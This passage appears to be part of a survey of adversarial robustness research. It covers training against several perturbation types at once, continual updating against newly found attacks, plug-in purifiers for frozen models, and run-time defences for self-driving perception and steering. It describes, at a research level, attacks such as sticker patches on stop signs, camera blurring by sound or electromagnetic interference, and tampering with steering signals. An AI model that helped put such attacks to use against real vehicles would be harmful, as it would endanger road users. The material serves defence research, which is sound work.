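Tramèr and Boneh prove that some perturbation types conflict, using an artificial problem with two classes, +1 and −1. Each input has one strong feature, $x_0$, which usually equals the label, and $d$ weak features, which are random with variance 1 and a mean of $\eta$ times the label, where $\eta$ is small. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.02$, the sum of the weak features averages +200 for class +1 and −200 for class −1, with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 98% of the time.

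An attacker with an ℓ1 limit of 2 can flip $x_0$ from +1 to −1 but can move the sum by only 2, so a classifier that relies on the sum resists this attacker. An attacker with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which moves the sum from about +200 to −200, but can hardly change $x_0$. Resisting this second attacker is therefore possible for a classifier that relies on $x_0$.

No classifier can resist both attacks. If the ℓ1 attacker flips $x_0$ in an input from class +1, the result is statistically identical to an input from class −1 whose weak features the ℓ∞ attacker has shifted upwards. Any label is therefore wrong for one of the two, so the average error over the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than giving every input the same label. Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same result for ℓ∞ noise and small rotations and shifts. They acknowledge that real data are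 more complicated, and the five-point drop on CIFAR-10 is much smaller than total conflict between the attacks would cause.

Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, make a related argument about colour changes and ℓp noise, such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞. The damage that small ℓp perturbations can do is proportional to the length of the loss gradient. To resist colour changes, the gradient must have no component along the directions in which colours can shift, but it must still have a sufficiently large component along some direction $u$ that separates the classes. Suppose $u$ has length 1 and lies at 30° to the space of colour directions, so its part outside that space has length 0.5. A gradient with no colour component must then be at least twice as long as a gradient parallel to $u$ to have the same component along $u$, so a small ℓ2 perturbation can do at least twice the damage.

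### Sampling one attack at a time

AVG and MAX run every attack on every image, so their training time grows with the number of attacks. Random sampling is faster because it draws only one attack for each batch. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2, StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor attacks. Random sampling reached a union accuracy of 30.76% after 13.15 hours, and AVG reached 30.39% after 51.55 hours. MAX reached 37.44% but took 61.09 hours.

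Croce and Hein refined random sampling in 2022 by drawing attacks in proportion to the network's recent loss under each. If that loss is twice as high under StAdv as under ℓ2, the network trains on twice as many StAdv batches as ℓ2 batches, on average.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, treat the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. In the standard version, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide the plays between trying out machines and using the one that has paid best. Here the options are attacks, and each attack's score depends on how quickly the network's loss under it has been falling and on whether training on it has raised or lowered the losses under other attacks. Training uses an attack more often if it has a high score or has rarely been used.

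The networks were fine-tuned on 21 attacks. Three were ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ noise, and most of the others were changes such as snow, blur and fog. Fine-tuning with the bandit method took about 2,400 seconds on average, compared with 47,000 for AVG. Plain random sampling was just as fast, so the saving comes from using one attack at a time, not from the bandit. On CIFAR-10, the bandit method's average robust accuracy was 51.79%, compared with 51.41% for random sampling, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The difference was larger on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where the bandit method averaged 57.76% and random sampling 55.91%. These are weighted averages, and the main results don't include union accuracy.

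### Separate settings for separate threats

If different attacks require conflicting weights, a network could use different weights for each. TaFD does this for groups of attacks with similar frequency spectra. Pixel noise mostly changes fine detail (high frequencies), while colour changes affect large areas evenly (low frequencies). A small classifier estimates which of six groups an input's perturbation belongs to. The network then filters its features for that group and processes them with weights trained for it.

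On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues report that TaFD averaged 60.2% accuracy over seven attacks, against 54.7% for AVG-style training, the best competing method. They do not report union accuracy, but it cannot exceed 34.4%, the accuracy under the most damaging attack, ℓ∞ noise. On one of the six combinations of dataset and network, TaFD averaged 12.2%, below a competitor's 14.1%.

TaFD also gives attackers a new target, since they could try to get an input sent to the wrong group. Xie and colleagues tested an attack that tried to fool the small classifier and the main network together. It often fooled the small classifier, but it reduced robust accuracy no further than an ordinary attack did. They suggest that the two aims interfered with each other. If so, the test does not rule out a more effective adaptive attack.

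*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) addresses the strength of an attack instead of its type. The network takes the expected ℓ∞ limit as an extra input and uses this to rescale its internal features. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 74.66% accuracy over five limits from 0 to 8/255, compared with 71.23% for an ordinary network trained on a range of limits.

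To get that average, Hou and Liu gave the network the exact perturbation limit in each test, which an operator would not normally know. With the setting fixed at 8/255, the average was 73.14% and clean accuracy fell from 93.85% to 87.44%. An attacker with a limit of 8/255 can also use any smaller perturbation, so the union accuracy of this fixed setting over the five limits is in effect its accuracy at the highest limit. That accuracy was 45.16%, only about two points above a network trained at 8/255 alone.

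### Grace periods and loss tolerances

All of these methods need a list of attacks before training starts. Dai and colleagues instead assume that the list grows while the system is in service. Their goal, *continual adaptive robustness*, sets limits on how badly the defended network may do at any time $t$. Let $K(t)$ be the set of attacks the defender knows by then, and let $\mathcal{L}(h_t, t)$ be the average loss of the current network $h_t$ when the worst attack in $K(t)$ hits each image. The *grace period* $\Delta t$ is the time allowed for recovering from a new attack. There are two loss tolerances, $\delta_{\text{known}}$ and the looser $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$:

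- If the defender learned of any attack less than $\Delta t$ ago, $\mathcal{L}(h_t, t)$ must be at most $\delta_{\text{unknown}}$.
- At all other times, it must be at most $\delta_{\text{known}}$.

Suppose the loss is the error rate, the grace period is one day, and the tolerances are 80% during the grace period and 50% after it. The defender learns of StAdv at noon on Monday. From then on, the network must classify at least 20% of images correctly under the worst known attack, and from noon on Tuesday at least 50%. A network trained only on ℓ2 noise would fail at once, because its accuracy under StAdv is about 2%.

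The grace period starts when the defender learns of the attack, although an attacker may already have been using it for weeks. Dai and colleagues accept that a real system would also need monitoring to discover unpublished attacks.

Retraining from scratch after each new attack is discovered would leave the network vulnerable for a long time, and keeping one general-purpose network forever would mean accepting more errors under attack. Dai and colleagues therefore train a network on one attack and briefly fine-tune it whenever another appears, which they call continual robust training.

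### Keeping the class scores close together

For this to work, a network trained on one attack should not do far worse under the next. Dai and colleagues derive a limit on the difference from the network's *logits*, the raw class scores that it later converts into probabilities. Write $h(x)$ for the list of logits for image $x$, and $C_1(x)$ and $C_2(x)$ for the sets of images that two attacks can make from $x$. Let $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ be the network's expected losses under the two attacks, with $\mathcal{L}_1$ the larger. For $n$ randomly drawn images, with high probability,

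$$\mathcal{L}_1(h)-\mathcal{L}_2(h)\;\le\; \frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_{x'\in C_1(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2+\max_{x'\in C_2(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2\Big)+D$$

The constant $M_1$ limits how fast the loss can change as the logits change, so the difference in loss between two attacked versions of an image is at most $M_1$ times the distance between their logits. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most the sum of their distances from the clean image's logits. If one attack moves the logits by 1.4 and the other by 2, the two sets of attacked logits can be at most 3.4 apart. The term $D$ allows for sampling error and shrinks as $n$ grows.

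The bound suggests penalising any attack that moves the logits far. Dai and colleagues add this penalty, which they call adversarial ℓ2 regularisation, to the training loss with a weight $\lambda$:

$$R(h)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the number of training images and $C(x_i)$ is the set for the attack in use at the time. The "ℓ2" in the name refers to the distance between logits, so the penalty works with any attack. It resembles the penalty in TRADES, which compares probabilities instead. To save time, the maximum is estimated with a single gradient step.

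The bound limits only the gap between two attacks. A network that gave every image the same logits would have no gap but would be useless, so the objective keeps the ordinary loss. Training on ℓ2 noise directly reduces only the ℓ2 term. The theory does not guarantee that the StAdv term will also fall, so the case for the penalty depends on experiments.

### Four attacks in sequence

In the main experiment, a CIFAR-10 network was first trained against ℓ2 attacks for 100 passes through the data. It was then updated for 10 passes each time a new attack was introduced, in the order StAdv, ℓ∞ and ReColor. Without the penalty, the ℓ2-trained network had 69.7% accuracy under ℓ2 noise but 2.08% under StAdv, and its union accuracy over all four attacks was 1.24%.

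Fine-tuning on StAdv alone raised StAdv accuracy to 54.5% but cut ℓ2 accuracy to 45.45%. Fine-tuning next on ℓ∞ noise alone restored ℓ2 accuracy but cut StAdv accuracy to 11.17%. After a third and final round on ReColor, StAdv accuracy was 3.93% and union accuracy was only 2.49%. This loss of earlier robustness is an example of *catastrophic forgetting*, a general problem when networks learn tasks one after another.

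Wang, Wei and colleagues explain the forgetting by how far the weights move. Suppose a network has trained on attack $p$ and now trains on attack $q$, and let $R_{\text{avg}}$ be its average loss over the two. A small step that helps against $q$ also lowers $R_{\text{avg}}$ if the gradients of the two losses point in roughly the same direction. The loss surface curves, however, and over a longer distance the curvature can outweigh the initial gain. They derive an approximate safe distance for the change in weights $\Delta\theta$:

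$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert < \frac{2\,\lVert\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\rVert\cos\psi}{\lambda_{\max}}$$

Here $\psi$, the angle between the two gradients, must be below 90°, and $\lambda_{\max}$ measures the sharpest curvature. As the attacks conflict more, the angle grows and the safe distance shrinks.

Defenders can limit forgetting by replaying earlier attacks during each update, which is easy because they still have the attack code. Dai and colleagues combined their own penalty with replay that used Croce and Hein's sampling rule. The table shows accuracy in per cent after each stage.

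| Latest attack added | ℓ2 | StAdv | ℓ∞ | ReColor | Union, known attacks | Union, all four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.84 | 48.23 | 34.00 | 65.46 | 69.84 | 31.27 | 17.17 |
| StAdv | 59.18 | 65.14 | 15.36 | 63.31 | 55.83 | 15.29 | 3.47 |
| ℓ∞ | 67.99 | 61.55 | 36.59 | 72.16 | 35.68 | 35.52 | 2.87 |
| ReColor | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 34.92 | 3.35 |

The network had most of its final union accuracy before any update. The penalty alone raised it from 1.24% to 31.27%, although the network had trained only on ℓ2 noise. The penalty lowered clean accuracy by less than two points and roughly doubled the initial training time. The StAdv update then halved union accuracy over the four attacks, because accuracy under ℓ∞ noise, which the defender did not yet know about, fell from 34.00% to 15.36%. Updating a network against one attack can therefore make it more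 vulnerable to another that nobody is testing for.

The whole sequence took 26.86 hours and ended at 34.92%, compared with 37.44% after 61.09 hours for MAX training from scratch. An appendix lists a shorter initial run, which would bring the sequence's total to about 21 hours. Clean accuracy was higher with the sequence, at 87.62% compared with 84.3% for MAX training.

The penalty was not essential to the final result. When Dai and colleagues left it out and used the MAX objective for each update, union accuracy ended at 36.02% after 26.75 hours in total. However, those updates took 4.00, 5.62 and 8.45 hours, and the network had almost no protection from StAdv before the first one. The penalty's main benefits are shorter updates and better protection while they run.

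These benefits may not carry over to other data. Training from scratch beat the updated networks on the other two datasets, CIFAR-100 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). On CIFAR-100, fine-tuning with the penalty was generally no better than fine-tuning without it. The penalty also helped much less against a longer list of attacks. In a CIFAR-10 test with twelve attack types and half the penalty weight, union accuracy rose from 0.10% to only 5.94%.

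### Updating a plug-in beside a fixed model

Continual robust training does not help a frozen model. In *Continual Adversarial Defense*, Wang, Ling and colleagues (2023) put the updates in a second network that runs beside the original. The original network, called the target model, never changes. The second, called the defence model, has the same architecture and is first trained on images attacked with PGD. A third, much smaller network sets how much weight the other two get for each input. Ideally, the target model gets most of the weight for clean images, and the defence model gets most of it for attacked ones.

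When a new attack appears, the defender collects ten attacked images per class, with their correct labels, and updates only the last layer of the defence model. The feature-extraction layers and the small weighting network stay as they were after the first stage. The last layer gains a new set of outputs for each attack. With ten classes, a cat might be class 3 in the original numbering, class 13 under the first new attack and class 23 under the second. The system divides the predicted number by ten and keeps the remainder, so all three count as "cat".

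The defender also stores one average feature vector, or *prototype*, for each class under each attack. It replays these prototypes during later updates to limit forgetting without keeping old images. In a test with four attacks of different kinds, average accuracy was 85.3% with prototypes and 78.5% without them. When Wang, Ling and colleagues removed the weighting network, accuracy fell most on clean images, from 95.8% to 55.9%.

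On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the system kept 81.9% to 83.7% accuracy against nine successive attacks. Its clean accuracy was 88.1%, compared with 89.8% for the target model alone. All nine attacks used ℓ∞ noise and differed mainly in how they searched for it, so learning from one helped against the next. On CIFAR-10, with a mixture of ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1 and few-pixel attacks, average accuracy over the attacks so far fell from 94.5% at the start to 78.2% after the ninth.

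These figures are much higher than those of Dai and colleagues, but the tests were much easier. The attacker knew the target model's architecture and training data but did not know about the defence, so these were transfer attacks. The figures are also averages rather than union accuracies. An adaptive attacker could attack all three networks together, but Wang, Ling and colleagues do not report such a test. Their results show that a defender can add protection against new attacks from a few examples without changing a frozen model, but not that the protection would work against an attacker who knows about it.

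### What an operator loses without updates

An operator who cannot update anything depends entirely on the first training run. In the CIFAR-10 sequence, freezing the ordinary ℓ2-trained network would have left union accuracy at 1.24%, whereas updates could have raised it to about 35%. Freezing the network trained with the penalty would have given up less than four points. Developers who know a model will be frozen therefore have good reason to add such a penalty, or to train on several attacks, even if this takes several times as long. If the model is already frozen, only a plug-in can make up the missing accuracy.

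Where updates are possible, the network is exposed from the first use of a new attack until the updated defence is in service. Fine-tuning took around three hours per attack in the regularised sequence, compared with 61 hours for retraining with MAX, but these times are for a network that classifies tiny images.

The other steps may well take longer than the training. Someone first has to notice the attack. Continual robust training then needs working code for the attack, and Continual Adversarial Defense needs labelled examples, 100 for ten classes or 1,000 for a hundred. The operator also has to test the new version and install it on every device. For a medical device, validation and any FDA review could take far longer.

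## Is a whole system harder to protect than a single network?

A self-driving car usually relies on several modules that feed one another. Perception finds road users and lane markings in the camera images, prediction estimates where the road users will go, and planning chooses the car's path. Adversarial training is harder for such a system than for a single classifier, because an attacker can interfere at more points and a small error in one module can grow in the next. Run-time defences, however, have more information to check. They can compare overlapping cameras, successive frames, or the car's expected and actual motion without changing a frozen network.

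### How an error spreads

*Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from UniAD, a driving model with five connected modules for tracking, mapping, motion prediction, occupancy prediction (which areas other road users will fill) and planning. After an attack on one street scene, UniAD wrongly predicted that many parked cars were about to move. The planning module chose a path to avoid them, and that path ran into a parked vehicle on the left.

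UniAD is an *end-to-end* model, which means developers train all the steps from sensor data to driving decision together. The survey *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) points out that mistakes in such models are hard to trace, because an error may arise in perception and become visible only in the car's controls.

Errors also build up over time, since each steering decision changes what the cameras record next. *AD2* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) measured this with two end-to-end driving models, Transfuser and Interfuser, in the CARLA simulator. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every collision or traffic violation. Transfuser scored 100 without an attack and 0.13 when the attacker blurred every camera frame. Blurring one frame in eleven, or about two per second, still reduced the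 score to 36.

These scores come from a single route and vary a lot. Interfuser scored 100 under some of the electromagnetic attacks but 74 without an attack, because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time. The collapse under constant blur is too large to be chance, but the smaller differences are weak evidence.

### Why one module's loss is a poor guide

An attacker on a classifier raises the loss on the final answer, but a driving system has a separate loss for each module, and the perturbation that most increases one of them may hardly affect the car's path. Suppose one perturbation shifts the estimated positions of ten parked cars far behind the vehicle by 3 metres each, and another shifts a cyclist just ahead by 1 metre. The first raises the tracking loss much more, but only the second is likely to cause a crash. Developers who train only against the perturbation with the highest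 tracking loss would therefore choose the first.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding noise to the input of every module. They chose each module's noise to raise a single module's loss, the sum of all the losses, or only the planning loss. Attacking the planning loss did the most damage to the planned path, and attacking single-module losses did by far the least. All three attacks require the ability to alter signals inside the model, which is much harder than altering a camera image.

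### Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training

Zhang and colleagues designed their training method, MA²T, around this mismatch. It fine-tunes a finished driving model in two alternating steps.

In the first step, MA²T searches for noise $\delta_j$ at the input of each module $j$. In UniAD, the noise for the tracking module goes into the camera images, and the rest goes into the signals that pass between modules. A five-step PGD search looks for the noise that most increases the total loss:

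$$\max_{\lVert\delta_j\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon_j}\;\sum_{j=1}^{N} L_j(\theta,\, x,\, \delta_1,\ldots,\delta_N)$$

Here $L_j$ is the loss of module $j$, $\epsilon_j$ is its noise limit and $N$ is the number of modules. A shared objective prevents the noise at one module from counteracting the noise at another.

The second step updates the model's weights to reduce the losses under this noise. Some losses fall faster than others, so MA²T gives each one an importance $W_j$ and adjusts it every 100 batches. It divides each module's latest loss by the one before to get a ratio $R_j$, and then computes

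$$\alpha_j = N\,\frac{e^{(R_j-\bar R)/\sigma}}{\sum_k e^{(R_k-\bar R)/\sigma}},\qquad W_j^{\text{new}} = 0.2\,W_j + 0.8\,\alpha_j$$

where $\bar R$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios. Take a model with two modules, both with importance 1. If one loss has fallen by 10% and the other by 30%, the ratios are 0.9 and 0.7, and the new importances are about 1.61 and 0.39. The module that is improving more slowly therefore gets more attention. In the UniAD training run the importances stayed much closer to 1 than this formula implies, at 1.023 for planning and 0.981 for mapping, so the method as run may differ from the printed description.

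The main tests used nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives with six camera views. The table shows the average distance in metres between the planned path and the recorded one over the next three seconds, for UniAD and for VAD, another end-to-end model. All the attacks are white-box.

| Test | UniAD before | UniAD after MA²T | VAD before | VAD after MA²T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
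| FGSM | 2.18 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| MI-FGSM (FGSM repeated with momentum) | 2.47 | 1.70 | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| PGD, ℓ1 | 1.56 | 1.55 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 1.62 | 1.52 | 1.24 | 1.18 |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

UniAD improved clearly under four of the six attacks. Ordinary adversarial training helped it less against the strongest of them, leaving an error of at least 2.15 metres under AutoAttack. Under the attack on the planning loss described above, MA²T cut UniAD's error by 3.49 metres, or 58%, but the error was still about 2.5 metres.

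The case for using MA²T on VAD is weak. MA²T reduced VAD's planning error by at most 0.11 metres under attack and increased it by 0.35 metres on clean images. The trained VAD planned better under two of the attacks than on clean images, which suggests that these attacks did not find its real weaknesses. Ordinary adversarial training was worse, and nearly always left VAD with a larger error under attack than no defence.

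Zhang and colleagues also tested the models' driving in CARLA, where the attacker added one precomputed noise pattern to every image without access to the model's gradients. The attack reduced VAD's driving score from 37.72 to 25.64, and MA²T brought it back to 35.39. UniAD's score fell only from 39.42 to 37.91 under attack and reached 38.86 after training.

MA²T is an offline defence that retrains the full system before deployment. It used three passes through the data, each of which took a whole day with UniAD. Freezing modules near the camera input during MA²T had little effect on robustness and sometimes improved it, but freezing the planning module reduced it considerably. A developer who gets the perception network from an outside supplier might therefore still gain much of the benefit by retraining only the later modules.

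### From steering networks to a production system

Earlier research on driving looked at simpler models. *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) tested three networks that each turned a single road image into a steering angle between −1 and 1. Deng and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the angle by more than 0.3, and they assumed that malware inside the car altered the images. Such an attacker could replace the whole image, but they argue that a driver would notice a replaced image on the car's display and miss faint noise.

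Of the five attacks tested, an iterative version of FGSM succeeded on 16% to 59% of images, depending on the network, while the other four succeeded on more than 90%. Those four were an optimisation method, a generator network trained to produce perturbations, and a "universal" version of each, which adds the same precomputed pattern to every image.

None of the four defences coped with all five attacks:

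- **Adversarial training** reduced the success of iterative FGSM, for instance from 59.2% to 39.3% on one network. The other four attacks still succeeded at least 89.5% of the time. Deng and colleagues used the weaker method of adding ready-made adversarial examples to the training data.
- **Defensive distillation**, which trains a new network to imitate the original's outputs and internal features, worked against iterative FGSM and the optimisation attack but not against the others.
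- **Hardware monitoring** looked for the extra computation that malware needs to build an attack inside the car. It could expose the two attacks that compute gradients for every frame, but the universal patterns needed almost no extra computation.
- **Feature squeezing** compares the steering angle for the original image with the angle for a simplified copy and raises an alarm if they differ too much. At the best setting, it detected 78% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of clean images. At 20 frames per second, that is about one false alarm every second.

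In all but one of the tests, fewer than 10% of the attacks built on one of the three networks succeeded on another. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the details of driving models secret, but secrecy protects little once an attacker can buy the car and extract the model.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, repeated the exercise with OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system in actual use. Its network estimates the distance to the car ahead. The attacks altered the part of the image showing that car. The table gives the average change in the estimate, in metres, under Auto-PGD, the strongest attack. A positive number means the car appears further away than in the clean image.

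| Defence | Car within 20 m | Car at 60–80 m | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 | none |
| Median blurring | 25.57 | 2.20 | about 20 ms |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 | −21.25 | about 20 ms |
| Adversarial training on four attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 | none |
| Repair with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 | 1–2 s |

Without a defence, a car less than 20 metres away could appear to be more than 40 metres away, so the system might brake too late. Random changes to the image corrected most of this error at close range but made distant cars appear about 21 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. Adversarial training had the best balance in this table, despite one very bad result on images with plain random noise, where distant cars appeared 43 metres too close on average.

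Chen and colleagues also tested YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on stop signs. Training it on sticker attacks lowered its mean average precision, a standard accuracy score for object detectors, from 72.65% to 40.78% under FGSM. Diffusion repair brought the score above 93% under every attack. The researchers appear to have made the attacked images in advance instead of designing new attacks for each defence, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better against all of these methods.

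### Comparing cameras and frames

Run-time defences can use information that a classifier of single photographs lacks. AD2, Sahu and colleagues' detector, takes images from three cameras with overlapping views at two successive moments. One part of the network compares the three views, and another compares the current frame with the previous one. A real object should appear in both overlapping views and not vanish or change colour within a twentieth of a second. AD2 runs outside the driving model and needs no access to its internal signals, so it works with a frozen model.

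Sahu and colleagues trained the detector AD2 on three attacks. Sound waves can disturb a camera's image stabiliser and blur the picture, electromagnetic interference can add coloured strips, and small digital perturbations can make the driving system detect objects that aren't there. AD2 correctly classified all 4,450 simulated test samples from a different route, including 1,780 without an attack. An earlier detector classified 98.1% correctly. Each AD2 check took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card.

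Even with no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%, at 95% confidence and assuming the samples were independent. At 20 frames per second, that could mean a false alarm every 30 seconds. The test attacks were the same three types used in training, and the attackers did not know about AD2. Sahu and colleagues argue that an adaptive attack would be hard to carry out because it needs very precise sound or electromagnetic signals, but this argument does not apply to the digital attack. AD2 only raises the alarm. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the car could then switch to a backup controller and park, but they leave this to future work.

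### Correcting the car's path

Some attacks bypass the cameras. *Resilient Path Tracking of Autonomous Driving under Few-shot Action Space Attacks* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who alters the steering signal after the driving model has produced it. Cleaning the camera images cannot help, because the attacker has not changed them.

In the simulated car, the steering command at each step is 10% new adjustment and 90% previous command. An attacker who adds the maximum disturbance of 1 to the adjustment therefore moves the command by only 0.1 at first, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the attacker keeps this up for ten steps, or one second, and the driving system does nothing to counter it, the shift grows to about 0.65. The attacker intervenes only when the car is changing lanes or overtaking, when a small deviation is most likely to cause a collision.

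The attacker does not know the driving model's internals but can practise against it in a simulator. Wu and colleagues assume that the driving model stays fixed after deployment, which lets the attacker train offline for as long as necessary. Goodfellow described the same advantage for attacks on fixed classifiers.

The path correction system defends a car by keeping its ordinary steering controller and adding a second one, trained by trial and error against simulated attacks. A detector switches on the second controller only when the car's movement doesn't match a simple model of how it should respond to steering. The system reduced deviation from the planned path by up to 78% under attack.

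### A different detector for every frame

*AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) generates new object detectors while the car is driving, so that the attacker has no fixed target. The paper mainly considers attacks that use stickers and projections to stop a detector from recognising a road sign, a person or a vehicle.

AdROD starts from an ordinary detector with weights $\Theta$. A small network takes random numbers and produces two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$, for each layer it modifies. The new weights are

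$$\Theta' = \Theta + BA$$

Producing two narrow matrices takes far less computation than producing a full set of weights. The generating network has about 10 million parameters, compared with 635 million for a standard design. The same random numbers also set how AdROD shuffles the pixels within each small block of the image, so each detector gets a differently scrambled picture, which it has learned to read. AdROD trains only on clean images, so its developers do not have to choose which attacks to prepare for.

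Both kinds of variation were necessary. In a test with patches on stop signs, the attack succeeded on 72.8% of frames against the original detector. Varying only the weights reduced this to 61.3%, varying only the pixel order to 49.8%, and varying both to 19.5%. However, accepting every object that any of ten detectors found produced many false detections, and mean average precision on clean images fell from 0.562 to 0.424.

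AdROD recovers most of this loss by using the disagreement between detectors. A patch tends to hide a real sign from some detectors but not others, whereas ordinary false detections are more similar across all ten. AdROD therefore keeps confident detections, adds the less confident ones on which the detectors disagree most, and merges the result with the original detector's output. This raised the clean score to 0.541, about the same as the 0.539 for adversarially trained versions of the detector.

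Running ten detectors on every frame is slow, at 5.4 frames per second on an embedded computer. An on-demand mode runs only the original detector until a tracked object suddenly disappears for more than three frames. It ran at 68.7 frames per second without an attack and averaged 13.9 during one. This mode cannot respond if a patch hides a sign from the beginning, because the system never starts tracking the sign.

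Wu and colleagues consider a weak attacker, who builds the patch against the original detector, and a strong one, who knows everything about AdROD except the random numbers it will draw. The strong attacker can still look for a patch that works on most of the detectors AdROD might generate. The stop-sign figures above measure what each component contributes, not AdROD's robustness against that attacker. AdROD leaves the original detector in place but needs its weights to build the variants, so it would not work with a network whose weights the supplier keeps secret.

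### Does a run-time defence slow the car too much?

Demontis and colleagues note that real-time limits and the tight loop between perception, planning and control leave little opportunity to detect or recover from an attack. A defence that delays every decision could make the car less safe even when nobody is attacking it, whereas adversarial training adds no delay.

This argument rules out only some run-time defences, because their measured delays vary widely. The table compares these delays for a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The AdROD delays are calculated from its frame rates and relative running times.

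| Defence | Added delay per frame | Distance travelled meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | none | none |
| AD2 | 0.16 ms | 3 mm |
| AdROD on demand, no attack | about 0.4 ms | 8 mm |
| Simple image filters | about 20 ms | 0.4 m |
| AdROD on demand, under attack | about 58 ms on average | 1.2 m |
| AdROD with ten detectors on every frame | about 171 ms | 3.4 m |
| Diffusion repair | 1–2 s | 20–40 m |

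The hardware differs between studies, so small differences in the table are not meaningful. Diffusion repair in this form is unusable in a moving car, as Chen and colleagues also conclude. AD2 and the idle form of AdROD add almost no processing time. Under attack, AdROD's on-demand mode takes a total of about 72 milliseconds per frame, within the 100-millisecond limit for perception that Wu and colleagues cite.

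That figure is an average, however. The on-demand mode stops as soon as one of the generated detectors finds the missing object. If it has to run all ten, a frame takes about 185 milliseconds and misses the limit. *ARES*, another defence for vehicles, switches to a slower and more robust detector only when it detects an attack. Both designs give an attacker a reason to trigger the defence on purpose. *Can't Slow Me Down* describes attacks that aim to slow a system down by overloading the last processing stage of an object detector, which puts the tasks that depend on it at risk.

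Adversarial training avoids this problem, but it makes planning less accurate even when no one attacks the car. MA²T increased UniAD's planning error on clean images by 0.20 metres and VAD's by 0.35 metres. A defence that stays idle until it is needed avoids most of this added error, provided that it rarely raises false alarms and still meets the time limit when it has to run in full.

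## Can a small network be trained to protect a frozen one?

An operator can train a neural network to act as a purifier for a frozen model. The purifier can restore much of the accuracy lost to attackers who don't know about it, sometimes after only minutes of training. It usually fails against an attacker who targets both networks together unless its developers trained it on such attacks, which still requires slow adversarial training.

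### The Rapid Plug-in Defender problem

Wu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Plug-in Defenders*, consider an operator who has just discovered an attack. The operator cannot change the deployed model $M$, has a handful of attacked images with their correct labels, and needs a defence quickly, with little computing power. These conditions rule out adversarial training and purifiers that must first learn from a large collection of clean images. Even Continual Adversarial Defense needs a second full network trained in advance.

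The proposed solution, CeTaD, uses a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) already trained for another purpose. The transformer $D$ takes the attacked image $x$ and outputs a correction of the same size. CeTaD adds this correction to the image, so $M$ receives $D(x)+x$. $D$ therefore only has to learn what to change, not how to reproduce the whole image. For example, if an attack has brightened a pixel from 0.500 to 0.531 and $D$ outputs −0.025 for that pixel, $M$ receives 0.506.

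To tune $D$, the operator runs the attacked images through both networks, measures the loss on $M$'s answers, and passes the gradient back through $M$ into $D$. The weights of $M$ stay as they are. Most of $D$ stays fixed too, because CeTaD adjusts only its layer-normalisation parameters. A normalisation layer takes a list of internal values $h$, subtracts their mean $\mu$, divides by their standard deviation $s$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

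$$\mathrm{LN}(h) = \gamma\,\frac{h-\mu}{s} + \beta$$

Tuning therefore solves

$$\min_{\gamma,\beta}\;\sum_i L\big(M(D_{\gamma,\beta}(x_i)+x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

over the few available examples. The base version of BERT, a transformer that Google trained on text, has 25 normalisation layers of 768 values each. That makes 38,400 adjustable numbers out of about 110 million. With only ten images to learn from, adjusting all 110 million would invite overfitting. The tuned part is small, but the whole transformer still has to run on every input.

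The gradient has to pass through $M$, so the operator needs a copy of the model and not just its outputs. CeTaD would suit a company that cannot retrain the network in its own product, but not a customer of a face-recognition service whose supplier keeps the weights.

### What ten examples buy

On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the undefended model's accuracy from 93.75% to zero. Wu and colleagues tuned a BERT defender on ten examples, one per class, in 14 minutes. Accuracy under attack rose to 44.34%, but clean accuracy fell to 68.75%. A defender using ViT, a transformer trained on images, gave 82.81% clean accuracy and 30.27% under attack. All these percentages are multiples of 1/512, which suggests a test set of 512 images and a margin of error of about four points on the lower figures.

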